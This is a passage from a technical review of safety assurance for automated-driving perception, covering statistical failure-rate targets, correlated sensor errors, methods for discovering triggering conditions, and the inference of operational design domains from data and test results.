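collisions per km = objects per km × probability of failing to brake for an object

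Suppose the target is at most one collision per 100,000 km. Developers show from road data that there is fewer than one object per 100 km, and from perception tests that the car fails to react to fewer than one in 1,000 objects. Multiplying these limits gives 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per km, or one per 100,000 km. If each claim has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence, because the chance that either is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

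The car measures the distance to the object many times as it approaches, and the errors are probably correlated. As the aircraft braking example showed, the assumption about correlation matters a great deal. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case. The car fails only if it fails in every frame, so its failure probability is at most that of the frame where failure is least likely. They assume independence only to show that a system is unsafe, because a system that misses the target under that optimistic assumption would also miss it under more realistic correlations.

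A direct test of the target would take about 300,000 km without a collision. Showing that perception meets its limit at 97.5% confidence takes 3,688 approaches without a failure. At one object per 100 km, that means about 369,000 km of ordinary driving, which is more than the direct test. Splitting the target still reduces the driving needed if developers can stage the approaches, or reuse earlier perception results when the ODD changes, but then they have to show that those approaches resemble the ones on the road.

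For a stricter target of one collision per million km, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road data could be enough at 90% confidence. This assumes that both true rates are half their limits. Each test then has an 80% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is about 64%. Testing the collision rate directly would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

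The result bounds only the overall failure rate, because 0.001 is an average over all objects. If one object in 2,000 is a black tyre on a wet road at night, a system could miss every such tyre and still have only half the permitted failures. To bound the failure rate for these tyres, developers would have to test them separately.

They also have to include failures that don't start with perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found in its simulations that safety depended mostly on how often the driving software failed after perception had worked. In some of these simulations, the software's failure rate was 1 in 1,000 after a perception failure and 1 in a million otherwise. If perception fails once in 10,000 encounters, perception failures lead to only about a tenth as many accidents as the driving software causes on its own. These rates were assumed, not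 measured, but they show that a good perception result doesn't guarantee that the vehicle meets its target.

### Redundant channels and correlated errors

Another way to split the target is to use two perception channels, such as a camera and a lidar, so that the car misses a vehicle only if both channels miss it. If their errors are independent, each channel can miss one vehicle in 1,000 and the pair will miss one in a million. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million encounters, but testing each channel to 97.5% confidence takes only 3,688.

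Gottschalk and colleagues show how quickly correlation removes this advantage. If both channels have the same small miss rate p and their errors have correlation ρ:

joint miss rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the pair misses 11 vehicles in a million, 11 times the target. With ρ = 0.6, it misses about 600, so the second channel catches only 40% of the vehicles the first one misses. In their most favourable calculation for fatal accidents, two independent channels reduce the data requirement from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

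The researchers measured these correlations on small image-classification tasks. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate data reduced it to about 0.58, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. Penalising shared errors during training lowered the correlation further, but strong penalties also made the networks less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that these are toy tasks, and a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit. Still, the results are good evidence that developers can't assume two networks' errors are independent just because they trained the networks separately.

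Proving a low correlation also takes a lot of data. To show that ρ is no more than 0.001 in this example, developers would need about 2.7 million encounters, nearly as many as for testing the pair directly. This is because ρ depends on how often both channels miss the same vehicle, which is the rare event developers were trying to avoid counting.

Weather can create this correlation even if the channels fail independently within each condition. Suppose 1% of encounters occur in dense fog, and each channel misses 5% of vehicles there and 0.05% elsewhere. Each channel then misses about 0.1% of vehicles overall, so if their failures were independent overall, both would miss the same vehicle about once in a million encounters. But in fog both miss the same vehicle 0.25% of the time, so the overall joint miss rate is about 25 in a million. Developers can find this effect by testing each channel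 separately in fog, but they still have to count joint misses there to rule out further correlation.

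## Finding the causes of failure that the listed attributes miss

Suppose the motorway detector tends to miss motorcycles that pass in front of one type of noise barrier. Its ODD has no attribute for barriers, so these misses are spread across all the strata and raise every miss rate slightly. Testing condition by condition would never isolate them.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a longer list of attributes may not solve the problem. An ODD describes the world as people see it, but a network computes with arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may not match any that people would write down. They point out that a learned model lacks two safeguards that other systems have. An engineer can design an ordinary component for a range of temperatures and fit a sensor that detects when the temperature leaves that range, and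 a human operator understands the operating environment in much the same way as the designers do.

They expect tighter ODDs, more edge cases and more training data to "plug a few more holes" at best, and to create false confidence at worst. They propose probing the trained model to find its actual operating domain, then looking for ways the rest of the system can manage the gaps. They would retrain only if a gap poses a severe risk and nothing else would mitigate it more effectively. They say they are unsure whether this is feasible.

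Two examples have been given of causes of failure that the listed attributes miss. In one, a detector labels street art as a bus. In the other, the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The street art is a good example because few engineers would think to list it. Tempe is weaker evidence because people can easily name "a pedestrian pushing a bicycle", and a longer list could have included it.

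### The case for conditions people can name

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues want the search for weaknesses to follow the ODD so that safety experts can understand the result and developers know what data to collect. Their software tags each object with listed attributes, searches for combinations with high error rates, and corrects those rates for tagging errors. It can't find a cause that isn't among the listed attributes. The tagger they use is also less accurate on dark or heavily hidden pedestrians, which are probably hard for the detector too.

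Assessors and operators also need named conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points to aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against specific requirements. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests notifying operators when a system reaches the edge of its ODD, although it concedes that the edge may be hard to detect. A driver can act on such a warning if it names a condition like fog, but not if it only reports an unusual pattern of values inside a network.

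Some of the attributes people list also correspond to physical limits. Less light reaches a camera at night, and all five detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear-day data performed worst at night.

Ryan and McDermid accept part of this case, since they want to translate what they learn about the model back into real-world terms, which they call a substantial challenge. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether engineers should choose those terms before or after studying the model.

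### Traffic signs that were easier to find at night

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, published in August 2026, offers a large test of how well familiar attributes predict difficulty. It covers 221,068 sequences, or more than 2,500 hours of driving, in over 60 countries. The miss ratio is the share of manually verified signs that the system failed to detect:

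| Condition | Sequences | Miss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Dusk or dawn | 12,395 | 0.36% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |
| Urban road | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Rural road | 69,443 | 0.66% |
| Motorway | 55,819 | 1.16% |
| Clear weather | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
| All | 221,068 | 0.49% |

Darkness, rain and snow were easier conditions than an engineer might expect. The study attributes the low miss ratios in bad weather to slower driving, which keeps each sign in view for longer. A car covers the last 200 metres before a sign in under seven seconds at 108 km/h and in more than 14 seconds at 50 km/h. Signs also reflect headlights strongly at night, while busy backgrounds can camouflage them by day.

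This supports Ryan and McDermid's warning against assuming that conditions difficult for people are difficult for a model. But fog was the worst weather condition, as people would expect, and speed is an attribute that people can name and a car can measure. The motorway function's ODD already includes speed. The speed explanation is also untested, because the study doesn't group its results by speed. Comparing wet and dry sequences recorded at the same speed on the same type of road would test it.

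The system combines a camera with lidar, and a tracker links detections of the same sign over time. The study doesn't report the system's processing delay or any test on board a vehicle. One step fills gaps in a track by interpolating between detections, which a moving car can't do until the later detection arrives. The study also doesn't state how far away a sign must be when the system first finds it, so a sign found too late to act on may count as a success. On a separate set of deliberately difficult scenes, the tracker's recall was only 0.74.

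The miss ratios are therefore not valid estimates for perception on the vehicle. The effect of speed probably applies there too, because any tracker gets fewer measurements of a sign that passes quickly. The night result is a poor guide for camera-only detectors, because lidar supplies its own light, and for objects without reflective coatings, such as pedestrians in dark clothes.

### Clustering the errors

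ISO 21448 suggests several ways to look for triggering conditions, which set off a hazardous weakness. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists these methods, which include analysing the ODD, boundary values and field experience. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work on lane keeping that starts from hazardous control actions and looks for their possible causes. These methods rely on what engineers already know or can deduce. Slice discovery instead starts from the model's errors and looks for a group of data, or slice, where those errors are unusually common.

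One approach, clustering, doesn't require anyone to label conditions in advance. Software groups test images that have similar errors and lie close together in a network's feature space. A person then looks at the groups with many errors and describes what the images in each group have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether such descriptions are correct. Fifteen people looked at groups of everyday photographs and wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought a detector did badly. For each one, the researchers looked for a new sample of matching images and measured:

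gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that match the description

Software ranked candidate images by their similarity to the description, and the researchers picked up to 40 that matched. They compared the detector's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

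People's descriptions were correct more often for groups of images from two clustering methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, than for random collections of errors. But the number of images in a group that fitted a description didn't predict whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

A group of failures can share an attribute that doesn't make the model fail more often. Suppose 1,000 images show signs in snow and the detector misses 30 of them, the same 3% that it misses elsewhere. A cluster of those 30 images would show only snow, and a team might collect more snow data than it needs. Testing the model on new images that match the group prevents this mistake, but the sample has to be large enough. If accuracy is 50% on 40 matching images and 70% on 100 typical ones, the 95% margin on the 20-point gap is about 18 points either way. For a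 driving model, the new images should also come from different drives, or they may show the same signs again.

### Asking language models for hypotheses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order and write the descriptions first:

1. A language model reads a short account of the task and lists likely causes of failure, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
2. A vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
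3. The vision-language model judges how well each hypothesis fits each object or false detection.
4. Software keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves.

The fit is a score between 0 and 1, calculated from the model's raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no":

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The trend test uses only objects that score above 0.5. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend, and it was inconclusive for "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples. Written hypotheses can also express relationships that simple tags don't capture, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person.

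Zhang and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark from about 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, then defined 21 slices for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. The scores below are for detection, and each is the share of a method's 5, 10 or 20 best matches that belong to a slice. HiBug2 is an earlier method that searches combinations of tags.

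| Matches counted | GH-ESD | HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

GH-ESD also proposed far fewer slices than HiBug2 (102 versus 3,666), and a larger share of them were relevant to a known slice (74% versus 36%). However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the relevance.

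The benchmark is easier than real use because it replaces the detectors' output with the correct answer for any object outside the defined slices, whereas real test data contain many errors that fit no slice. The slices are also all ones that people could describe, so a high score doesn't resolve Ryan and McDermid's objection. Used alone, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 for ten matches, while those drawn from the images scored only 0.21. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from recalling known difficulties. This makes the method a good way to extend an engineer's list, but the results are weaker evidence that it can find causes nobody has thought of.

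The trend test uses the same images that are under analysis, so it does not confirm a finding on fresh data. It also takes the steepest trend among many small groups, which makes chance findings more likely. A stricter version, based on rank correlation, agreed with the known slices about as well as the original test and remained stable after a correction for multiple tests.

Zhang and colleagues applied one hypothesis to other data. They searched COCO's training images for bicycles partly hidden by people and gave those images more weight in further training. The mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training. This is encouraging, but they didn't test whether giving extra weight to an unrelated set of bicycle images would help as much, so it's unclear whether this particular slice mattered. The mAP also covers all bicycles, not just the partly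 hidden ones. To confirm the weakness itself, developers would set the hypothesis and score threshold before applying them to new recordings, have people check the matches, and compare the miss rates.

### Looking for surprising scenes with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used one to study missed vehicles in lidar data, most of it from European motorways. Experts at Bosch drew the diagram, which linked misses to occlusion, reflections, light, weather, road condition and whether the object was cut off at the edge of view. Software then filled in the tables by counting:

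chance of a miss in given conditions = missed objects in those conditions / all objects in those conditions

For each test object, the software calculates the share of training objects that had an outcome at least as improbable. If the share is below 5%, the outcome counts as surprising, and a scene with more than 5% surprising outcomes goes to the experts. For example, if the detector almost never misses fully visible vehicles in good light, a scene where it misses three out of ten such vehicles would stand out.

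The method flagged under 4% of test scenes on average. In the run that flagged the most scenes for misses, the experts saw a possible new cause in 33 scenes and none in 29. They then added candidate causes to the diagram and recalculated the tables. Adding traffic density cut the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, so they accepted it. Adding vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, raised the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Adding whether the driving was urban or on a motorway made little difference, but only 863 of about 200,000 data points were urban, and they did not decide whether to include it.

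Some flagged scenes revealed problems with the data or the requirements. Eight contained labelling errors, and five showed cars on a trailer, similar to the motorcycle on a trailer that the detection requirement left undecided. The misses in the 29 unexplained scenes may be due to chance, or they may have causes that people don't notice, as Ryan and McDermid would expect. Recording the same places again would help distinguish these possibilities, because chance misses should mostly disappear.

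Adee and colleagues tested the new diagram on a random fifth of the same recordings, and they acknowledge that training and test data are usually highly correlated. Fewer surprises also don't prove that traffic density causes misses, because dense traffic hides vehicles and some third factor could be responsible. A better test would use new drives and compare miss rates for equally hidden vehicles in light and dense traffic.

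### Using data-quality measures to find weak cases

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) describe a method in which developers choose a measure of the dataset, such as pairwise coverage, and add test data if the measure falls short of its target. They then run the model on the added data. If performance drops, the new data have exposed a weakness, and developers repeat the process with another measure.

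In a railway example, the test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%), but the labels did not include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to every image, the score for identifying track and other parts of the scene fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. This is a clear case of the false confidence that Ryan and McDermid describe, although almost anyone could have thought to include fog.

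A drop in performance is too weak a test on its own, because any sufficiently damaged image will cause one. In a second example, artificial snow raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.3% to 32.6%. Images made to trigger unused patterns inside the network raised it to 98.3%, but similar images may never appear on a road. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking whether artificially created inputs can occur within the ODD. They used synthetic images because they lacked resources, so confirming either weather result would require images of real fog or snow and clear images of the same places for comparison.

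### Deciding whether a weakness is real

Whichever method finds a slice, developers should write down its definition and the limit it has to meet before they collect the confirming data. They also need to allow for an inconclusive result. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, provide a suitable procedure. Their lidar detector rejects boxes when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the target limits the share of wrong boxes among those it accepts. They choose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, then apply it unchanged in another, such as rain. A confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes there decides the outcome:

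- If the whole interval is within the limit, the target holds in the new condition.
- If the whole interval is above the limit, the target fails there.
- If the interval includes values on both sides, the data don't settle the question.

When each frame was counted as independent, some tests at long distance and in rain showed that the target was missed. When whole recorded sequences were counted instead, as the correlation between frames requires, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough data to show that any target was met, and no test showed a failure. It will be even harder to confirm that a target is met on a slice that makes up a small part of such a dataset. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect boxes didn't fall in rain, so it gave no warning either.

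Developers can apply the same three outcomes to the miss rate in a slice, and then choose what to do:

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add an attribute | People can name the cause and label it reliably | Traffic density |
| Add data | Training on more examples lowers the miss rate | Bicycles partly hidden by people |
| Change the system | The sensor gets too little information, or more data don't help | Signs that pass too quickly on motorways |
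| Record a known weakness | The risk is small, or the evidence is inconclusive | Surprising scenes with no visible cause |

Adding an attribute to the test plan is usually worthwhile even if developers also choose another remedy, because it lets them measure whether the remedy worked. Adding the attribute doesn't change where the vehicle may drive unless developers also redraw the ODD.

Ryan and McDermid have good reason to consider the system before retraining, although developers often collect more data first. A retrained model may fail in different places, so every earlier slice needs testing again. For motorway signs, a lower speed or a longer-range camera would give the detector more time without changing the model.

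Recording a weakness is reasonable if its contribution to the risk is small. If one sign in 10,000 stands in front of a mural and the detector misses 30% of those signs, they add only 0.003 percentage points to the overall miss rate. But if every car on one route passes such a sign, the risk there is much higher than the average. The record should therefore include where the condition occurs, the miss rate with its interval, the harm a miss could cause, and the evidence that would justify reopening the decision.

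## Inferring the operating domain from data and model performance

Developers usually write the ODD first, then collect data and test the model against it. Once they have recordings and test results, they can also work backwards and infer the domain from them. This domain could be the conditions the data cover or the conditions in which the model performs well enough, and the two can differ. The invented motorway detector's test set has 1,000 encounters in light rain with low sun, so the data cover that condition, but the detector misses 15% of the vehicles in it.

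People call both results an ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the concept is not well defined, and that ODD monitors range from checks on high-level operating conditions to checks on the ranges and distributions of a model's input data. It adds that developers often use machine learning because nobody can specify the domain well. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that the ODD of a system with learning elements may be hard to determine in advance. It defines an ODD as a set of working points, each of which pairs a context with what the system can do in that context. For the motorway function, 110 km/h on dry roads and 80 km/h in light rain are two such points.

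### Where the data are

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe how to build a domain from recorded conditions. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured values, such as speed and altitude. Developers separate the records known to be inside the domain from those known to be outside, and set aside some of the inside records. They merge repeated records of the same condition, because duplicates would shift the boundary. The remaining inside records become anchor points.

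Each anchor gives any condition x an affinity between 0 and 1. The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself and falls along a bell curve with distance. The method combines the affinities from all N anchors:

affinity(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

If two anchors each give a condition an affinity of 0.5, the combined affinity is 0.75.

The width of each bell curve depends on the distance d from the anchor to its nearest neighbour. For a single attribute, with m as the median of these distances, the width is approximately:

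width = √(ln N) × m × e^(−d/2m)

With 1,000 anchors, an anchor at the median spacing gets a width of 1.6m, and one five times as isolated gets 0.2m. Closely spaced recordings therefore merge into a continuous region, while a lone recording adds only a small area around itself.

Next, the software calculates the affinity at every known outside point. If any affinity exceeds a set maximum, the software takes the point with the highest affinity, narrows the curve that contributes most to it, and repeats until no outside point exceeds the maximum. This succeeded in all 72 synthetic trials and excluded at most 5% of the genuine inside points that had previously qualified.

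Finally, developers use the inside records they set aside to choose a threshold. Suppose they have 999 of these and accept wrongly excluding 10% of inside conditions. They sort the records by affinity and set the threshold at the 100th lowest. A new inside record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, provided that the new record is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the held-out records. Records from next winter might not meet this assumption. The guarantee also does not limit how often the method wrongly includes a condition.

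### What the aircraft tests showed

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on preliminary versions of the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Earlier research had defined the ODD for each part, so they could compare the inferred domain with a known one. They used a million test points for each part, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged parameter range and half scattered near the anchors. To calculate precision and recall, they counted the points inside the known ODD as the ones the method should accept.

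| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the threshold for 10% wrongful exclusion | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The precision is a real improvement over accepting every point, which would have given only 0.79 and 0.74. But at the calibrated threshold, the method rejected 41% and 54% of the points inside the known ODDs, far more than 10%. The 10% applies to conditions distributed like the recordings, whereas the test points also covered large parts of the ODD missing from the recordings. A carmaker using the method would rule out usable conditions because nobody had recorded them.

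A separate test removed a region from the middle of the vertical domain. The removed region contained states where two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors, wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from this region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when it also had points from the region marked as outside. The 0.55% figure applies only where developers already know what to exclude. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not exclude an unsafe region that has no marked points.

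Adding attributes makes the threshold more important. In a synthetic domain with five attributes, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86.4% of the points outside the true domain because small contributions from distant anchors add up. For example, 1,000 anchors that each contribute an affinity of 0.001 produce a combined affinity of 0.63. With calibrated thresholds, the method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points in three synthetic domains, including one with five attributes. A driving ODD has many more attributes, and some, such as road type, are categorical, so the aircraft results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a car's camera.

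Christensen and colleagues state that their domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so even a perfect reconstruction would not establish safety. The domain includes unsafe conditions if the recordings contain them, so the method would accept light rain with low sun for the motorway detector. They also haven't tested the effect of mislabelled records. An isolated wrong label would have little effect because its curve would be narrow, but the tagger that labelled 1,980 ordinary images as heavy rain could fill a region with false anchors.

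### Estimating the boundary of good performance

To infer the operating domain from performance, developers need to find the set of conditions where the miss rate stays within a limit. Finding that set from a limited number of tests is called level-set estimation. A common tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smoothly varying quantity between tested points and gives each estimate an uncertainty that grows with distance from those points.

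*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes how to extract a safe set from such a model. A condition joins the set only if the probability that its failure rate is within the limit reaches a chosen confidence, such as 95%. These invented estimates for the motorway detector use a limit of 5%:

| Rain | Estimated miss rate | Standard deviation | Probability of meeting the limit | Decision |
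|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/h | 3% | 1 point | 97.7% | Include |
| 2 mm/h | 3% | 2 points | 84% | Exclude for now |
| 4 mm/h | 8% | 1 point | 0.1% | Exclude |

The software selects each new test for the largest predicted increase in the safe set. It would therefore test at 2 mm/h, where the detector may be good enough and more tests could show it, rather than at 4 mm/h, where more tests would probably only confirm that it isn't.

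*Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) applied a similar idea to adaptive cruise control. The conditions were the speeds of two cars and the initial gap between them, and the safe set contained the starting states from which the gap never closed to zero. The model was simple enough to calculate the true boundary for comparison. The adaptive method first reduced uncertainty across the whole range, then concentrated its tests near the boundary, while random sampling was no more likely to hit the boundary at the end than at the start. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, used Gaussian process classification to find the performance boundary of an automated vehicle approaching a traffic jam, and concluded that the approach was feasible and would make testing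 more efficient.

These savings depend on being able to test under any chosen conditions, which is easy in a simulator but not on a public road, where developers can't summon 2 mm/h of rain. The method also assumes that performance changes smoothly as conditions change. If a camera fails suddenly when drops of a certain size reach the windscreen, a Gaussian process may smooth over the failure. Because the tests cluster near the boundary, developers can't use the raw average of the test results as the miss rate on the road.

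### Learning rules and rejecting uncertain cases

A decision tree describes the operating domain in a form that people can read. The algorithm repeatedly splits the test results on the attribute that best separates successes from failures, for example by whether the distance is above or below 15 metres. Each final group, or leaf, is defined by a short list of conditions, and developers keep the leaves whose failure rate is low enough.

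Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built such a tree for a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. They grew the tree on 1.2 million results with weather varied evenly, so that rare weather was well represented. They used about 400,000 separate results, with weather sampled from ten years of German observations, to calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf at 99.99% confidence. If the calculation treats every result as independent, the actual confidence should be a little lower, because many results came from the same simulated sequence.

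The tree's estimate can jump at a split, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different error rate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better overall score, but all five tended to underestimate errors, with overconfidence scores from 0.06 to 0.11, compared with less than 0.000001 for the single tree. The single tree is the better choice for drawing an ODD, which needs a definite boundary anyway.

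Readable rules can still be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used decision trees to refine the ODD of an automated parking system from simulations. One of their printed rules excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, but another, for the same light and sun conditions, permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough. If "fog" in the rules means visibility in metres, as in the paper's attribute table, the rules for heavier rain at those speeds permit visibility of up to 2,615 metres and exclude anything clearer, so better visibility could take the car outside its ODD.

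Engineers should therefore check every learned rule against physics. They can also constrain a decision tree to follow a known effect, so that worse visibility never changes its answer from "no" to "yes". But a surprising rule isn't always wrong. The traffic signs, for example, were easier to find at night. New tests on both sides of the split are a better way to check such a rule than intuition.

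Selective prediction leaves the written ODD alone and rejects individual cases in which an error is too likely. Developers then report two numbers, the share of cases the system accepts and the error rate among them. If the motorway function could recognise light rain with low sun and stop relying on its detector there, it would accept 99% of encounters and miss:

(0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2%) / 0.99 = 0.64%

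This compares with 0.78% when it accepts everything.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) studied error estimates that such a system could use for traffic sign recognition. The study added nine kinds of defect, including rain, haze and dirt on the sign, to 1,307 image series, each showing an approaching sign in about 30 frames. Each series kept the same combination of defects throughout, which reproduces the correlation between successive frames of one sign.

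A sign classifier always has an image of a sign to accept or reject, but an object detector that misses a motorcycle produces no box to reject. To guard against misses, the system has to reject the whole scene or condition.

### Turning a haze setting into a visibility limit

Performance limits often come in units that an ODD can't use. For example, Hawkins's stop-sign model passed its test up to a haze setting of 0.5. Weather stations don't report that setting and drivers couldn't judge it, so the ODD has to state the limit as a visibility in metres.

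The conversion depends on distance, because a sign further away has more fog in front of it. If the setting is again taken as the haze's share of the light in each pixel, the optical model for synthetic fog gives:

visibility = −3 × distance / ln(1 − haze setting)

For a setting of 0.5, the visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the sign:

| Distance to the sign | Equivalent visibility |
|---|---|
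| 14 m | 60 m |
| 20 m | 87 m |
| 40 m | 173 m |
| 80 m | 346 m |

The safety requirement covers signs up to 80 metres away, so the test supports a visibility limit of about 350 metres at most. A slower vehicle that only needs to detect signs within 40 metres could drive with a visibility of 175 metres, so the ODD should set visibility and speed together. The robustness requirement specifies good performance in "high" fog but gives no number. The most severe fog band in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's table is visibility below 60 metres. At 60 metres, the haze test supports detection only within 14 metres, which is far too late for most cars to stop.

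Even 350 metres is only a candidate limit, because the mAP can be high even if the model misses distant signs, and the formula may not describe the filter the testers used. Developers would need to record signs at known distances in real fog, measure the visibility with a meter, and find the visibility at which the miss rate reaches its allowed maximum. They should then set the ODD limit at a higher visibility, to allow for uncertainty in both the miss rate and the meter reading.

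### Why the chosen domain needs fresh test data

Suppose developers divide a domain into 100 cells and run 50 independent tests in each. Unknown to them, the model has a miss rate of 2% in every cell. The chance that a cell shows no misses is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so about 36 cells will look perfect.

If the developers keep only those cells, they will have 1,800 tests without a miss. If they treat these as an ordinary test, the bound for a test without misses would put the miss rate below 0.17% with 95% confidence. The true rate is still 2%, about 12 times as high. Selecting the cells removed the recorded misses but did not lower the miss rate on the road, so 1,800 new tests in the same 36 cells would produce about 36 misses.

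Selection does help when the cells' true miss rates differ. Suppose 50 cells have a miss rate of 0.1% and 50 have 5%. About 48 of the good cells and 4 of the bad ones pass. If the cells are equally common, the average miss rate is 0.47% over the kept cells, compared with 2.55% over all 100. But every kept cell had zero misses in the data used to select it, so those data can't identify the four bad ones.

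Developers need one dataset to draw the boundary and another to measure performance inside it, because a boundary can fit chance features of the test results used to draw it. Gerber and colleagues grow a tree on one set of results and calculate its error bounds on another. Learned rules, Gaussian processes and rejection thresholds need the same separation. For road data, the second set should come from different drives.

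Developers can use the second dataset this way only once. If the chosen domain fails and they redraw its boundary to exclude the new misses, they have used those data to select the domain too, so they need fresh data to test the revised one. As with merged strata, a fresh random sample from the whole domain bounds only its average miss rate, not the rate in each cell.

### Fragmented domains and boundaries the vehicle can't observe

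The 36 lucky cells would probably be scattered across the domain, with failures between them. Even a genuine performance boundary can be ragged, which makes the ODD hard to drive in. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that every exit from the ODD requires a fallback, such as reduced functions or a stop, and that each fallback carries some risk.

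How often a vehicle leaves its ODD depends on how long the excluded conditions last. Suppose developers exclude conditions that make up 1% of driving, and the vehicle travels at 100 km/h. If those conditions last ten seconds at a time, the vehicle leaves its ODD 36 times per 1,000 km. If they last half an hour at a time, it leaves once per 5,000 km. Removing a condition from the ODD can therefore lower the miss rate and still make the vehicle less safe.

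Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, use small domains for a different purpose. They divide an ODD into narrow "micro-ODDs", place cubes of various sizes in the vehicle's path as obstacles, and record whether it crashes or stops safely. This is a sensible way to build up evidence incrementally. Developers can then merge neighbouring micro-ODDs where the vehicle passes into a single simple region, so that it doesn't have to switch itself on and off at every internal boundary.

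A simple region may leave out some good conditions, but people can understand it and the vehicle can apply it. Developers can also set different limits for leaving and re-entering the domain. The motorway function might hand over at 2.5 mm/h of rain and become available again only below 2 mm/h, which would prevent repeated handovers when the rain hovers around the limit. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the gradual fall in affinity to warn operators before the system reaches the hard boundary. For a performance-based domain, the warning would have to depend on the estimated miss rate instead.

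Some boundaries depend on attributes the vehicle can't measure. Gerber and colleagues' tree can use the distance to a pedestrian, which the simulator always supplies. On the road, a car that has missed the pedestrian can't measure that distance without another sensor. A tree used to restrict driving should contain only attributes that the vehicle can measure when its detector fails, such as rain, light and speed. Developers can use the other attributes to plan tests or improve the model.

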